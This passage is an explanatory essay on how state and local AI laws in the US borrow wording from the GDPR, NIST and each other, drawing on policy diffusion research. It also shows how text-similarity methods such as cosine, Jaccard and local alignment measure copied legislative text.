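# How Copied Templates Spread AI Governance Language Across Jurisdictions

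## Where AI rules get their wording

AI rules in the United States share much of their wording. Privacy statutes in Virginia and Colorado, for example, both let a consumer opt out of "profiling in furtherance of decisions that produce legal or similarly significant effects." Profiling means the automated evaluation of a person, and the decisions concern matters such as loans, housing and jobs, so the clause covers many uses of AI, although neither legislature passed it as an AI law. The idea and part of the phrase go back to Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a qualified right to avoid wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on state AI policy, counts at least nineteen states that have adopted comprehensive privacy laws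 since 2018. Most of these laws regulate automated decisions or profiling, with requirements that echo the European article.

Somebody drafting the next such bill has good reasons to reuse the phrase. Time is short, since many legislative sessions last just a few months. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke noted in *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) that 46 state legislatures would open in 2026 and that the other four, including Texas, convene only every other year. Few legislative offices have staff who know machine learning. A phrase already in force elsewhere also carries less legal risk than a new one, since lawyers have had time to look for its gaps. Companies that operate nationally also ask for consistency. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, a press release from a technology trade association, Jones (2026)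 complains that firms working across state lines face varying definitions, obligations and enforcement standards.

These are possible motives, not evidence of why any particular drafter copied a text. Political scientists who study policy diffusion, the process by which one government's choices affect the choices of others, have a longer list. A text that serves as the starting point for other jurisdictions' rules is a template, whether or not its author meant anyone to copy it. The GDPR is a template in this sense, although its drafters were not writing for lawmakers in Virginia or Colorado.

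### Which rules bind whom

A bill is a proposal and binds nobody. In 2024, Washington state legislators introduced a bill that would have required employers to tell workers in writing about using AI to evaluate them. A bill becomes a statute when the legislature passes it and the governor signs it or lets it become law unsigned, or when the legislature overrides the governor's veto. A statute binds whomever it names, as when Colorado's 2024 AI Act put duties on the developers who build "high-risk" systems and the deployers who use them on people.

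Most AI bills never become law. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a report by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, counted 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which 144 (about 12 percent) became law, and 634 in 2024, of which 99 (about 16 percent) did. California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to take care not to enable catastrophes, went through several rounds of revision and passed the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Failed bills stay in the public record, and drafters elsewhere can copy them as easily as statutes, so tracing wording through statutes alone will miss some of the copying.

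An executive order is an instruction from a governor or president to the agencies they oversee. Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro's order on generative AI calls for state agencies to use the technology within a structure that tests for bias and protects privacy. The order does not bind private companies that use the same software, except perhaps those that want to sell to the state. Governors have also set up bodies to study AI and recommend rules. Kohler describes a subcabinet in Maryland and task forces in Massachusetts and Rhode Island.

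Agencies issue both regulations and guidance, which are easy to confuse. A regulation has the force of law, within the power a statute gives the agency. Guidance recommends conduct or explains how the agency reads the law, but it is not legally binding. A state education department's advice to schools on chatbots is usually guidance, so a district can ignore it without breaking the law, though doing so may be unwise.

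Cities also govern AI through both ordinances and internal policies. An ordinance is a local law passed by the city council, and it binds people and businesses in the city as far as state law allows. New York City's 2021 law, for example, requires a bias audit before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. An internal policy binds the city's own staff and applies to outside vendors only through their contracts. A city manager or technology office can often issue one without a council vote, so it needs far less political agreement than an ordinance and is probably easier to copy in full.

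### Sources, and ways of using them

Drafters of all these instruments draw on a handful of sources:

- International principles are statements that governments agree on together, such as those of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies whose definition of an AI system turns up in many American laws.
- Federal frameworks are voluntary documents from Washington, above all the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets out how an organization can find and manage the risks of its AI systems.
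- Other states' laws offer text that has already been through a legislature.
- Model bills are templates for legislation, and usually come from a company, an association or an advocacy group.
- Model policies do the same job for the internal rules or guidance of an agency, city or school district; the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, publishes a set of them.

How a drafter uses a source matters as much as which source it is. The simplest use is to copy the text more or less unchanged, as Congress also does. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the Act, a draft House members released in June 2026, includes text from an older bipartisan bill that would give the Commerce Department's AI testing center a basis in statute.

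Adapting means taking the text or structure of an existing rule and changing it. Scholars of diffusion call the changes reinvention. In 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A 2026 Illinois bill, which has since become law, "piggybacked" on elements of both and added a requirement that developers hire an independent auditor, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Connecticut legislators took the two laws' protections for whistleblowers at frontier companies but left out the risk assessments and incident reports, according to Brennen (2026) in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, a midyear review by the director of New York University's Center on Technology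 Policy.

Drafters who incorporate a text by reference name it instead of reproducing it. Colorado's 2024 act offered companies a legal defense if, among other things, they complied with the latest version of NIST's framework. The statute didn't have to include any of the framework's language, so software that looks for matching passages would find little, even though the influence is clear. Because the act referred to the latest version, its practical content could change whenever NIST revised the framework. The term can be confusing because lawyers also say that a bill "incorporates" another bill's text when someone has copied the text into it.

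Other rules share an idea but not wording. California and Florida both enacted laws in 2024 requiring disclosure in certain political advertisements that use AI. Florida's covers ads that show a real person doing something that never happened, with intent to injure a candidate or mislead voters. One state may have learned from the other, but two legislatures facing the same election and the same worry about faked video could easily have chosen disclosure independently. Disclosure is a standard remedy in campaign law, so a shared topic, remedy and year are weak evidence of borrowing.

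Shared wording is better evidence that one law copied another, but it isn't proof. Text reuse means that two documents have the same or nearly the same wording, whatever the cause. Colorado might have taken its profiling clause from Virginia, or both might have taken it from a third document. Some matching text is boilerplate, standard legal wording that recurs in bills on every subject. For example, a reader learns nothing about AI policy from a clause that keeps the rest of an act in force if a court strikes down one part.

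### How much state legislation there is

Langehennig and Roney (2026) give the broadest count in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*. They searched about 1.45 million state bills with a two-stage keyword system, which they checked against the AI database of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), and identified 3,124 AI bills with high confidence. A language model, with human validation, then classified each bill as regulatory, promotional or procedural. Regulatory bills made up 61.7 percent, or a little over 1,900. About a quarter were purely procedural, creating a task force, study or report but no substantive policy, which leaves roughly 13 percent that promote AI.

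The procedural quarter of bills shows that a bill's title can be misleading. One state's Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act, which became law in 2026, commissions a study of chatbot regulation but imposes no rules directly, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026, chatbots, kids, and high-risk*, from the startup advocacy group Engine. The three categories can also overlap. Utah's 2024 AI act regulates AI by requiring some chatbots to disclose that they are not human, supports study by setting up an office to work on future proposals, and promotes AI by offering companies temporary regulatory relief so that they can test products.

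State AI bills aimed at the private sector rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) figures cited in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. By March 20, 2026, lawmakers in 44 states and the District of Columbia had introduced more than 800 AI bills of all kinds that session, according to NCSL figures reported in *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), by the think tank Free State Foundation.

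In the newest national count, Brennen found that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 as of July 1, not counting another 28 on data centers. That pace was slightly slower than in 2025, when states had enacted 121 AI laws by the same date and 159 by December. The 2026 total will be higher than 109 because states including California and Illinois completed AI laws after Brennen's cutoff.

No count of state AI laws is definitive, and the totals differ largely because organizations include different kinds of laws. Some trackers leave out laws about how state agencies buy software, for example. For 2025, Brennen counts 159 laws and MultiState counts 144. *From Proposal to Passage*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with many industry members, lists only 27 for 2023 through 2025 combined because it includes only laws with implications for private companies that develop or deploy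 AI. The wider counts are probably the better guide for a study of copied wording, since text about task forces and government purchasing can be copied just as text about companies can.

### Why states write these rules, and whether Washington can stop them

States and cities write AI rules largely because Congress has not. The law firm Loeb & Loeb noted in *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) that no comprehensive federal AI statute exists, and that was still true at the start of December 2026. The only federal entry on the Future of Privacy Forum's list is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a narrow law against intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones. Even when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress." Cities also write rules because their employees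 already use AI tools and need to know what they may put into a chatbot.

The Trump administration and some members of Congress want to displace many of the state rules. Overriding state law, which lawyers call preemption, takes a valid federal law. In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Later that year, on December 11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework in which it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard."

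On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement, which rests on the theory that federal law implicitly preempts a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answered that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, and its director had already said much the same about the president. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a trade-press article of November 29, describes the year's main attempts at preemption as an order, a framework and a proposed statement, "none of them a statute." An order can send government lawyers to court or hold back grants, but it cannot by itself repeal a state law.

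Pressure can still change state law without repealing it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both went to court over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law built around notice to consumers. Brennen also thinks the executive order may have influenced which subjects states legislated on. The order listed child safety and data centers as areas that federal preemption should not cover, and states legislated heavily in both in 2026, though Brennen grants that both would have drawn attention anyway.

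In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the Great American AI Act draft, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Another supporter, Representative Erin Houchin, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in a statement published by Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*. Copying complicates that argument but does not defeat it. States enacted 14 chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, and by Brennen's account most of them build on California's and New York's. The laws share warnings that the chatbot is not human and measures on self-harm and on sexual content involving minors, but they differ over age verification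 and parental supervision. The shared provisions save companies some work, but companies still have to read each state's additions.

The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan. They introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to two committees, according to *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking service LegiScan. The bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would preserve state procurement, protections for minors, rules for deployers and users, and laws of general application. The three areas are close to the shared subject matter of the California, New York and Illinois laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.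 So the bill as introduced would most directly affect one of the clearest cases of states building on one another's text.

That bill may change. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and on November 19 Trahan published a section-by-section outline calling for "floor preemption," under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast points out that somebody would then have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

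## Why governments copy one another: the theory of policy diffusion

Political scientists were studying why states copy one another decades before legislators wrote rules about AI. The modern research began with Jack Walker, who supervised an internship program in Lansing, Michigan's capital, in the 1960s. Walker noticed that lawmakers there often asked agency officials whether other states offered a precedent for a program under review. Baumgartner (2006) describes this in *The Diffusion of Innovations Among the American States*, an essay with the same title as Walker's 1969 article.

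### Leaders and followers

Walker called a policy an innovation if it was new to the state adopting it, so even a legislature that copies a twenty-year-old law from the state next door is innovating. According to Boehmke and Skinner (2012), Walker built on Everett Rogers's research into how new agricultural technology spread among farmers. Walker scored the states on how early they had adopted 88 programs. In this and other early studies, the states that adopted policies earlier were larger, wealthier and more cosmopolitan than those that adopted them later.

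Walker also grouped states that had adopted many policies in a similar order and checked whether each group lay in one region. Berry and Berry (1990) point out in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* that this test can miss copying. If one policy starts in Oregon and another in New York, states will adopt the two in different orders even when both spread from neighbor to neighbor.

California and New York appear on both lists of leading states that Connor and Clauset (2018) use in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, one based on reputation and the other on a statistical score. They are obvious places to look for the source of AI wording, though a leader's early adoption is little help in predicting what happens nationally. Connor and Clauset gave statistical models 40 facts about each of 170 state policies, such as its subject and the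 wealth and ideology of its early adopters, to predict which became national. The models were right about 57 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for guessing that none would. This doesn't refute Walker, since the test was about federal action and not about whether other states followed the leaders.

### Causes inside and outside a state

Before 1990, most researchers explained a state's adoption of a policy either by its own politics, economy and population or by the example of nearby states. Berry and Berry combined the two explanations, using a theory that the chance of innovation depends on how motivated officials are, what obstacles they face and what resources they have for overcoming them. A neighbor's earlier adoption is one such resource because it lets officials see how the policy turned out and makes an unpopular policy easier to defend to voters.

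They tested the idea on state lotteries, which New Hampshire started in 1964. Each year in which a state still had no lottery counted as one observation, and the model estimated the chance that the state would adopt one that year. In simplified form:

P(adopts this year, given no lottery yet) = Φ(a + b₁ × neighbors with lotteries + b₂ × fiscal health + b₃ × income + b₄ × religious fundamentalism + election timing)

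Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. The method, event history analysis, became standard in the field. Only about 3 percent of the roughly 900 observations were adoptions, but lotteries in neighboring states still affected adoption after the model accounted for conditions inside the state. For an otherwise average state with poor finances in an election year, the predicted chance of adoption rose from 2 percent with no lottery neighbors to 30 percent with six. In the year after an election, with moderate finances, the same increase in neighbors raised it only from 0.1 percent to 6.5 percent.

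Berry and Berry read this contrast as support for their theory that outside examples matter most when officials already have a motive to act. That is plausible, but the contrast comes partly from the form of the model. The equation has no separate term for the contrast, and Φ is nearly flat where probabilities are close to zero, so the same number of neighbors will always add less to the probability there.

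Counting neighbors with lotteries also doesn't show why they mattered. Legislators may have learned from them that lotteries raise money, or they may have wanted to stop their own residents from crossing the border to buy tickets.

### Four mechanisms

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tried to separate the reasons governments copy one another. They followed the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each adopted three kinds of antismoking law: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits in restaurants, and rules to keep cigarettes from young people. They use cities "learning" or "competing" as shorthand for what mayors, council members and other officials do.

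Learning means that officials look at how a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it if it succeeded. For example, cities were more likely to adopt an antismoking law as more of their state's population came under similar local laws. Economic competition means that officials consider what they might lose to other places, or gain from them. In the classic example, states that fear attracting poor people from their neighbors may cut welfare benefits in a "race to the bottom."

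Imitation means copying another government to look like it. Shipan and Volden compare it to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did. Officials in a smaller city may adopt a bigger neighbor's smoking rules because they want people to see their city the way they see the bigger one. In coercion, one government, usually a higher one, uses money or law to limit another's choices. The U.S. federal government got states to lower speed limits and raise drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway funds.

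Shipan and Volden found signs of all four mechanisms. When they tested imitation alone, a city was three times as likely to adopt a law if its nearest bigger neighbor already had it. Adding the other mechanisms to the model cut that estimate by more than half, mainly because much of the apparent imitation was learning. The effect of imitation also faded fastest. When they measured the influences with a two-year delay, the imitation estimate fell by nearly half, while the estimates for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

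A bigger neighbor's law had less influence on larger cities. It raised the odds of adoption by 59 percent for a city of 50,000 people and by 34 percent for a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million. Coercion, by contrast, worked on large and small cities alike. Where a state law barred local rules, the odds that a city would pass one fell by 94 percent.

These measures are indirect. The learning measure is the share of a state's population already under a similar law. It shows that officials had a chance to learn, but not that any of them read an evaluation. Shipan and Volden defend it by arguing that antismoking laws were clear successes, since cities rarely repealed them and later health research supported them. They concede that it is harder to know what anyone learned when there is little evidence of success. There is little such evidence for most AI laws, because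 they are at most a few years old.

Gilardi (2016) reports a consensus on three broad mechanisms: learning, competition and emulation, which is roughly what Shipan and Volden call imitation. Coercion is not among them. A government's prestige also depends partly on party. For example, Republican-controlled states might imitate one another on voter identification, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024). Legislators in some states could therefore treat a California AI law as a model, while others treat it as a warning.

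### What each mechanism should do to the wording

Neither the lottery study nor the antismoking study compared texts. Shipan and Volden put all restaurant restrictions in one category because the possible variations were nearly endless. Predictions about wording therefore have to come from the logic of each mechanism.

If officials are learning from other governments, they should borrow selectively and only after seeing a law's effects, which may not be clear for months or years. A drafter who wants to know what worked has reason to keep the clauses that did, fix or drop those that caused trouble, and take text from more than one place. The source could be a small or obscure state if its law worked well.

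Imitation should be quicker and less discriminating. A legislature that copies California in order to resemble it does not need to wait for results and has little reason to edit. The borrowed text should therefore usually stay close to its prestigious source, perhaps including parts that fit the new state badly. However, a legislature can also imitate with little effort by passing a bill with the famous bill's title and main idea but not much of its text.

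Competition should mostly affect a bill's obligations and exemptions. Legislators who worry that companies will leave may keep the definitions and general structure of another state's bill but lower the fines, delay the effective date or add exemptions for certain products, companies or uses. But Shipan and Volden note that governments sometimes gain from matching their neighbors, as with uniform infrastructure. If a state can attract business by letting companies comply once for several states, competition favors identical text.

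Under coercion, the required terms should appear almost exactly as the higher government wrote them, while the rest of the document varies. A state that must define a term in a certain way to receive a grant will probably copy that definition and write its own enforcement section. Preemption instead leaves fewer or weaker local laws, so its main effect may be that some text is never written.

These patterns overlap a good deal. If a small state copies a California chatbot law word for word, its legislators may admire California, may have concluded that the law works, or may want to spare companies a second set of rules. The text would be the same in all three cases. The motive for a weakened copy is no easier to infer. Its sponsors may have feared losing employers, learned that the original was too burdensome, or needed more votes. A definition that matches a federal document may be there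 because a grant required it or because the drafter trusted the agency that wrote it.

Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from outside the text. Timing helps, because imitation should be fast. Distance also helps, because competition for restaurant customers is local but officials can learn from anywhere. Distance is probably a weaker clue for AI companies, which can sell software from any state. The terms of a grant can show whether a government was under pressure. Hearings and sponsors' statements can show what reasons legislators gave, although a sponsor is more likely to cite good results elsewhere than a wish to imitate California.

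Policy diffusion may also show in how people talk about a policy. *Policy Diffusion*, a text-based study of smoking restrictions, finds that the policy's prevalence among the states that tend to influence a given state helps predict some of the ways people in that state describe the issue. Other states can therefore influence public debate before a state passes a law, and comparing statutes alone would not detect that influence.

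### Professions and national organizations

The four mechanisms mostly describe one government reacting to another. Sociologists use a broader concept, institutional isomorphism, to explain why organizations come to resemble each other. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell 2000, first published in 1983) starts from the paradox that people acting rationally make their organizations more alike as they try to change them. It describes three processes. Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by governments and others on whom an organization depends. Mimetic isomorphism is copying under uncertainty, when goals are vague or the technology is poorly understood. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions, whose members carry shared training and standards from job to job.

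The coercive and mimetic processes closely resemble coercion and imitation, but the normative process adds the influence of professions. Privacy lawyers, procurement officers and school technology directors in different states read the same guidance and go to the same conferences, so they could easily write similar AI policies without copying one another. Walker observed in the 1960s that experts seemed to communicate more intensely within their own networks than with local politicians. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) describes a similar school of thought in research on whole countries, which traces policy norms to expert communities and international organizations. In the text of policies, professional influence should appear as shared vocabulary and a shared order of topics, with few long matching passages and no obvious leader.

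National organizations can have a more direct effect because they give legislators the text. Tyler and Gerken (2021) make this case in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, whose title refers to Justice Louis Brandeis's image of a state as a laboratory that can try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. They doubt that state officials could do this alone, because officials are short of money, time and expertise and have little reason to experiment when they can copy someone else's success. They attribute the many new policies that states do produce to networks of interest groups, activists and funders. These networks do most of the work needed to enact the policies, give elected officials incentives to support them, and use federal power to change the conditions in which states act.

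In Iowa, Republicans won full control of the state government in the 2016 elections and soon changed the law on public-sector unions. The bill drew heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills. An affiliate of a national network of right-leaning think tanks published briefs supporting the bill, and the Iowa chapter of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group, pressed lawmakers to pledge their support. A study that considered only which states border Iowa would miss the role of these groups.

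Hertel-Fernandez (2022) provides more systematic evidence from two datasets of ALEC model bills. Lawmakers relied on the bills more when they lacked the time and resources to write their own, especially if they also sympathized with business. This suggests that model bills partly substitute for staff. *Courts-First Federalism*, an article on advocacy groups and model legislation, reports that the text of these bills sometimes appears verbatim in state codes and sometimes changes in the legislature.

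When several states copy the same model bill, a researcher who doesn't have that bill may credit the text to whichever state acted first. Near-simultaneous bills in distant states are a reason to look for a common source. It is less clear how far Tyler and Gerken's account extends, since they deliberately leave aside policies that lack national salience. Organized networks have obvious reasons to care about a law on AI developers, but they may care much less about a city's rules for its own staff.

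### Why later adopters may improve a policy, or copy it with less thought

Drafters rarely leave a borrowed policy unchanged, and some reinvention is unavoidable. A Vermont bill can't give enforcement powers to the attorney general of California. A reader can learn little about how carefully the drafter thought from changes like that, and more from changes to who must comply, what they must do and what happens if they don't.

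The optimistic view of reinvention is that later versions of a law should be better than earlier ones because governments learn from one another. Officials who adopt late can see which definitions courts found vague, which duties companies ignored and which exemptions turned out too wide. They can fix these problems more easily because earlier adopters have already exposed them.

But late adopters are often the places least able to do that work. In the antismoking study, larger cities acted first and were better at learning from others, while smaller ones were more prone to imitate. Legislatures with few staff may copy more text for the same reason. Shipan and Volden note that officials may also take wide adoption without repeals as a sign of success. This is reasonable if the earlier adopters checked the results for themselves. But if most of them also relied on the policy's popularity,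 twenty adoptions may reflect only two or three independent judgments.

Learning and less thoughtful copying could happen at once, with well-staffed states repairing a text that others pass along unchanged. The edits should help tell the two apart. Officials who are learning are likely to make most of their changes where earlier laws ran into trouble. Those copying with less thought are likely to preserve mistakes, such as a reference to a section that doesn't exist in the new bill or a definition that the original state has since corrected. A lack of edits is harder to interpret, since a careful drafter might study a clause and decide it was already good.

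### Self-driving cars as a test case

States began regulating autonomous vehicles more than a decade before the recent wave of AI bills. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued guidance, but states remained free to set their own rules. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) uses a database of laws passed from 2010 to 2023 to chart which states had covered six topics: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing and registration, operator requirements, testing, and data privacy.

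California was the only state with laws on all six topics, and ten states had none. Mallinson and colleagues call California a clear leader, though not on every component. They also see regional patterns. For example, they describe Northeastern states as cautious and focused on safety, and Southern states such as Texas and Florida as more permissive about testing and deployment. Their regional account is a little inconsistent, because they name Illinois among the Midwestern leaders in research and development, but their chart shows no Illinois law on any of the topics.

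Several details fit the theory. California restricts the use of wireless devices by people operating autonomous vehicles, while Florida exempts them from its ban on using such devices while driving. New York and North Carolina require a license for those testing the vehicles, but Georgia waives it when the automated system is driving. Competition for a new industry would produce looser rules like Florida's and Georgia's, and Mallinson and colleagues note that legislators often point to rival states, especially neighbors, when promoting a new policy. Kansas set up an advisory committee before settling on rules, which looks more like an attempt to learn. Only five states had laws on vehicle data privacy, perhaps because such laws take a lot of time and expertise to write.

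Each of these facts has other explanations, though. Florida's legislators may have preferred light regulation regardless of what other states did. The categories are also broad. Connecticut's entry under commercial policy includes a power to enter private property to restore rail service, and Indiana's includes the repeal of a surcharge tax on motor carriers. Neither has much to do with self-driving cars, so two states' laws can fall under the same category while having almost nothing in common.

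Alabama and Arkansas are a more promising pair. Both exempted platoons, groups of electronically linked trucks that travel close together, from ordinary traffic rules in some circumstances. Both also authorized autonomous commercial vehicles and set minimum insurance for certain commercial operators. One legislature may have copied the other, both may have worked from a text supplied by the trucking industry, or each may have responded separately to similar companies. The chart doesn't show which happened, because Mallinson and colleagues recorded the topics each state covered but did not compare the wording of the laws.

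## Measuring copied text, and what it has shown about state legislation

A lawyer could compare the Alabama and Arkansas truck laws in an afternoon, but comparing every pair of bills in fifty legislatures by hand would take too long. Researchers instead use software that scores how much wording two texts share. Several scoring methods exist, and they can give very different scores for the same two passages.

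The European Union's AI Act, for example, describes an AI system partly as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs." Colorado's 2024 AI Act uses the phrase "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs." Most readers would say the two clauses express the same idea in nearly the same words.

### Five ways to compare two passages

The simplest method counts words and ignores their order. The software lists every word that occurs in either passage and records how often each passage uses it, which turns each passage into a list of numbers, or vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors A and B is:

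cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times each passage uses word i. The score is 1 if the passages use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. The EU clause has ten words, each used once. Colorado's has eleven, including "the" twice. Multiplying the two counts for each word and adding the products gives 9: one each for "infers," "from," "receives," "how," "to," "generate" and "outputs," and two for "the." The cosine is therefore 9 / (√10 × √13), or about 0.79.

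Cosine similarity is useful for finding bills on the same subject, but it can miss a change in meaning. "The developer shall notify the deployer" and "the deployer shall notify the developer" get a perfect 1, although they put the duty on different companies. Long bills on one subject also tend to score well even if nobody copied anything, because they use the same vocabulary.

Comparing short sequences of words takes some account of order. The software splits each passage into every run of, say, three consecutive words, and then calculates the Jaccard similarity:

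J(A, B) = sequences in both passages / distinct sequences in either passage

The EU clause has eight three-word sequences and Colorado's has nine. They share four: "infers from the," "receives how to," "how to generate" and "to generate outputs." Together they have 13 distinct sequences, so the score is 4/13, or 0.31. This is much lower than the cosine because changing one word can change three sequences. The two sentences about developers and deployers score 1/7, or 0.14.

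Longer sequences make accidental matches rarer but miss more real copying. The EU and Colorado clauses share no six-word sequences. Jaccard also works badly when the documents differ greatly in length. If a drafter copies a 200-word passage into a 10,000-word bill, the score is only about 0.02. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the share of the shorter text's sequences that appear in the longer one.

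Local alignment is better at finding a copied passage inside a long bill. The usual version is the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which two scientists published in 1981 for matching genetic sequences. It looks for the best-matching stretch of two texts and tolerates some changes within it. Matching words add points, while mismatched words and gaps, where one text has a word that the other lacks, subtract them. The software fills in a grid with one text's words down the side and the other's across the top, using this rule:

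M(i, j) = the largest of: M(i−1, j−1) + s; M(i−1, j) + g; M(i, j−1) + g; 0

M(i, j) is the best score for any alignment ending at word i of one text and word j of the other. The value s is a reward if those two words match and a penalty if they don't, and g is the penalty for a gap. The zero lets the software drop a poor alignment and start again. The best alignment ends at the highest number in the grid, and the software traces it backward from there.

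*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) gives 3 points for each matching word and subtracts 2 for a mismatch and 3 for a gap. An earlier team had chosen these values by testing them on 165 bills in which experts had marked reused text. In the EU and Colorado clauses, "infers from the" scores 9 points. The middle, where "input it" lines up with "inputs the system," loses 7 for two mismatches and a gap. The last five words add 15, for a total of 17. An exact copy of the EU clause would score 30. The method is slow, and because it keeps only the highest-scoring stretch, it can miss much of the copying if a drafter rearranges the sections.

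Fuzzy sentence matching compares each sentence of one bill with each sentence of another. One common version counts the smallest number of words that an editor would have to add, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / number of words in the longer sentence

Turning the EU clause into Colorado's takes three edits, so the score is 1 − 3/11, or 0.73. This method shows which sentences match, but it does poorly when a drafter splits or merges sentences. Statutes are hard to compare this way even without such changes, because a single legal sentence can run through a dozen numbered paragraphs.

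Of these methods, only sentence embeddings are designed to compare meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network calculates from a sentence. Developers train the network so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, which researchers can compare using the cosine formula. Embeddings can therefore match a definition to a paraphrase that shares almost no words with it. But a high score is weak evidence of copying, because two drafters who define the same thing independently may also get one. Embeddings can also rate two sentences as very similar when one uses "may" and the other "shall," a difference that matters a great deal in law. The EU and Colorado clauses have no single embedding score because each network produces its own.

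Small choices in preparing the text also affect the other four methods. One is whether to treat "input" and "inputs" as the same word:

| Method | Words as written | "Input" and "inputs" as one word |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count cosine | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Three-word sequences (Jaccard) | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Fuzzy matching by word edits | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Local alignment (an exact copy of the EU clause scores 30) | 17 | 22 |

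A researcher who counts fuzzy scores above 0.8 as matches would therefore find a match in the second column but not the first. Dropping very common words, as many studies do, lowers the cosine for the original clauses from 0.79 to 0.73. A statement that two laws are "80 percent similar" means little without a description of the method and how the text was prepared.

### Half a million state bills

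Linder and colleagues applied local alignment to about 500,000 bills from 2008 to 2015, including many that failed. These bills make about 125 billion pairs, far too many to align, so the team used a search engine to find the 500 most similar bills for each one and aligned only those, leaving out pairs from the same state. Most AI legislation came well after this period, and researchers from the ACLU and Brown University have since used text comparison to study it.

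This still produced about 225 million alignments. The median score was 18, and about 1.3 million scores were above 100. If the EU and Colorado clauses were the only matching text in two bills, the bills would score 17, just below the median. Even an exact copy needs at least 34 words to pass 100, so that cutoff would miss a short definition copied word for word into an otherwise original bill. This is a serious limitation for research on AI laws, where a definition can decide which companies the law covers.

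Any cutoff trades precision, the share of flagged pairs that are real matches, against recall, the share of real matches that the software flags. A high cutoff suits a journalist who wants to accuse a legislator of copying, while someone looking for every text that might derive from a definition needs a lower cutoff and more time to check the results.

To test their similarity scores, Linder and colleagues took 1,000 bills from tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills by policy. They then checked whether high-scoring pairs came from the same table, as 6 percent of all pairs did. Precision was very high for alignment scores above 100, but recall was close to zero. On a summary measure that covers all cutoffs and has a maximum of 1, alignment scored 0.17, cosine 0.15 and random guessing 0.06. Alignment's advantage over cosine was small given how much more computing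 it needs. Two bills can address the same policy without sharing any text, so the low recall is a less serious weakness than it seems.

In a second test, they used a map of policy diffusion that Desmarais and two colleagues had earlier inferred from 35 years of adoption dates. In one version of the analysis, the total alignment score was about 46 percent higher for pairs of states where the map showed one regularly following the other. The third test compared the ideologies of bills' sponsors. The distance between sponsors made very little difference to the median score, but the highest scores were more common when the sponsors were ideologically close.

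All three results are what one would expect if the scores measure similar policy, as Linder and colleagues intended. They are less direct evidence of copying, since like-minded legislators working on the same problem may use similar language without copying each other. The 165 bills that experts had labeled provide a more direct test of copying, but the sample is much smaller.

Standard legal wording is another source of false matches. John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp, who had earlier used alignment to trace ideas through Congress, had people label passages as boilerplate or substance and trained software to discard the boilerplate. Linder and colleagues reduce the scores of common text instead:

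adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average cosine with 1,000 random alignments)

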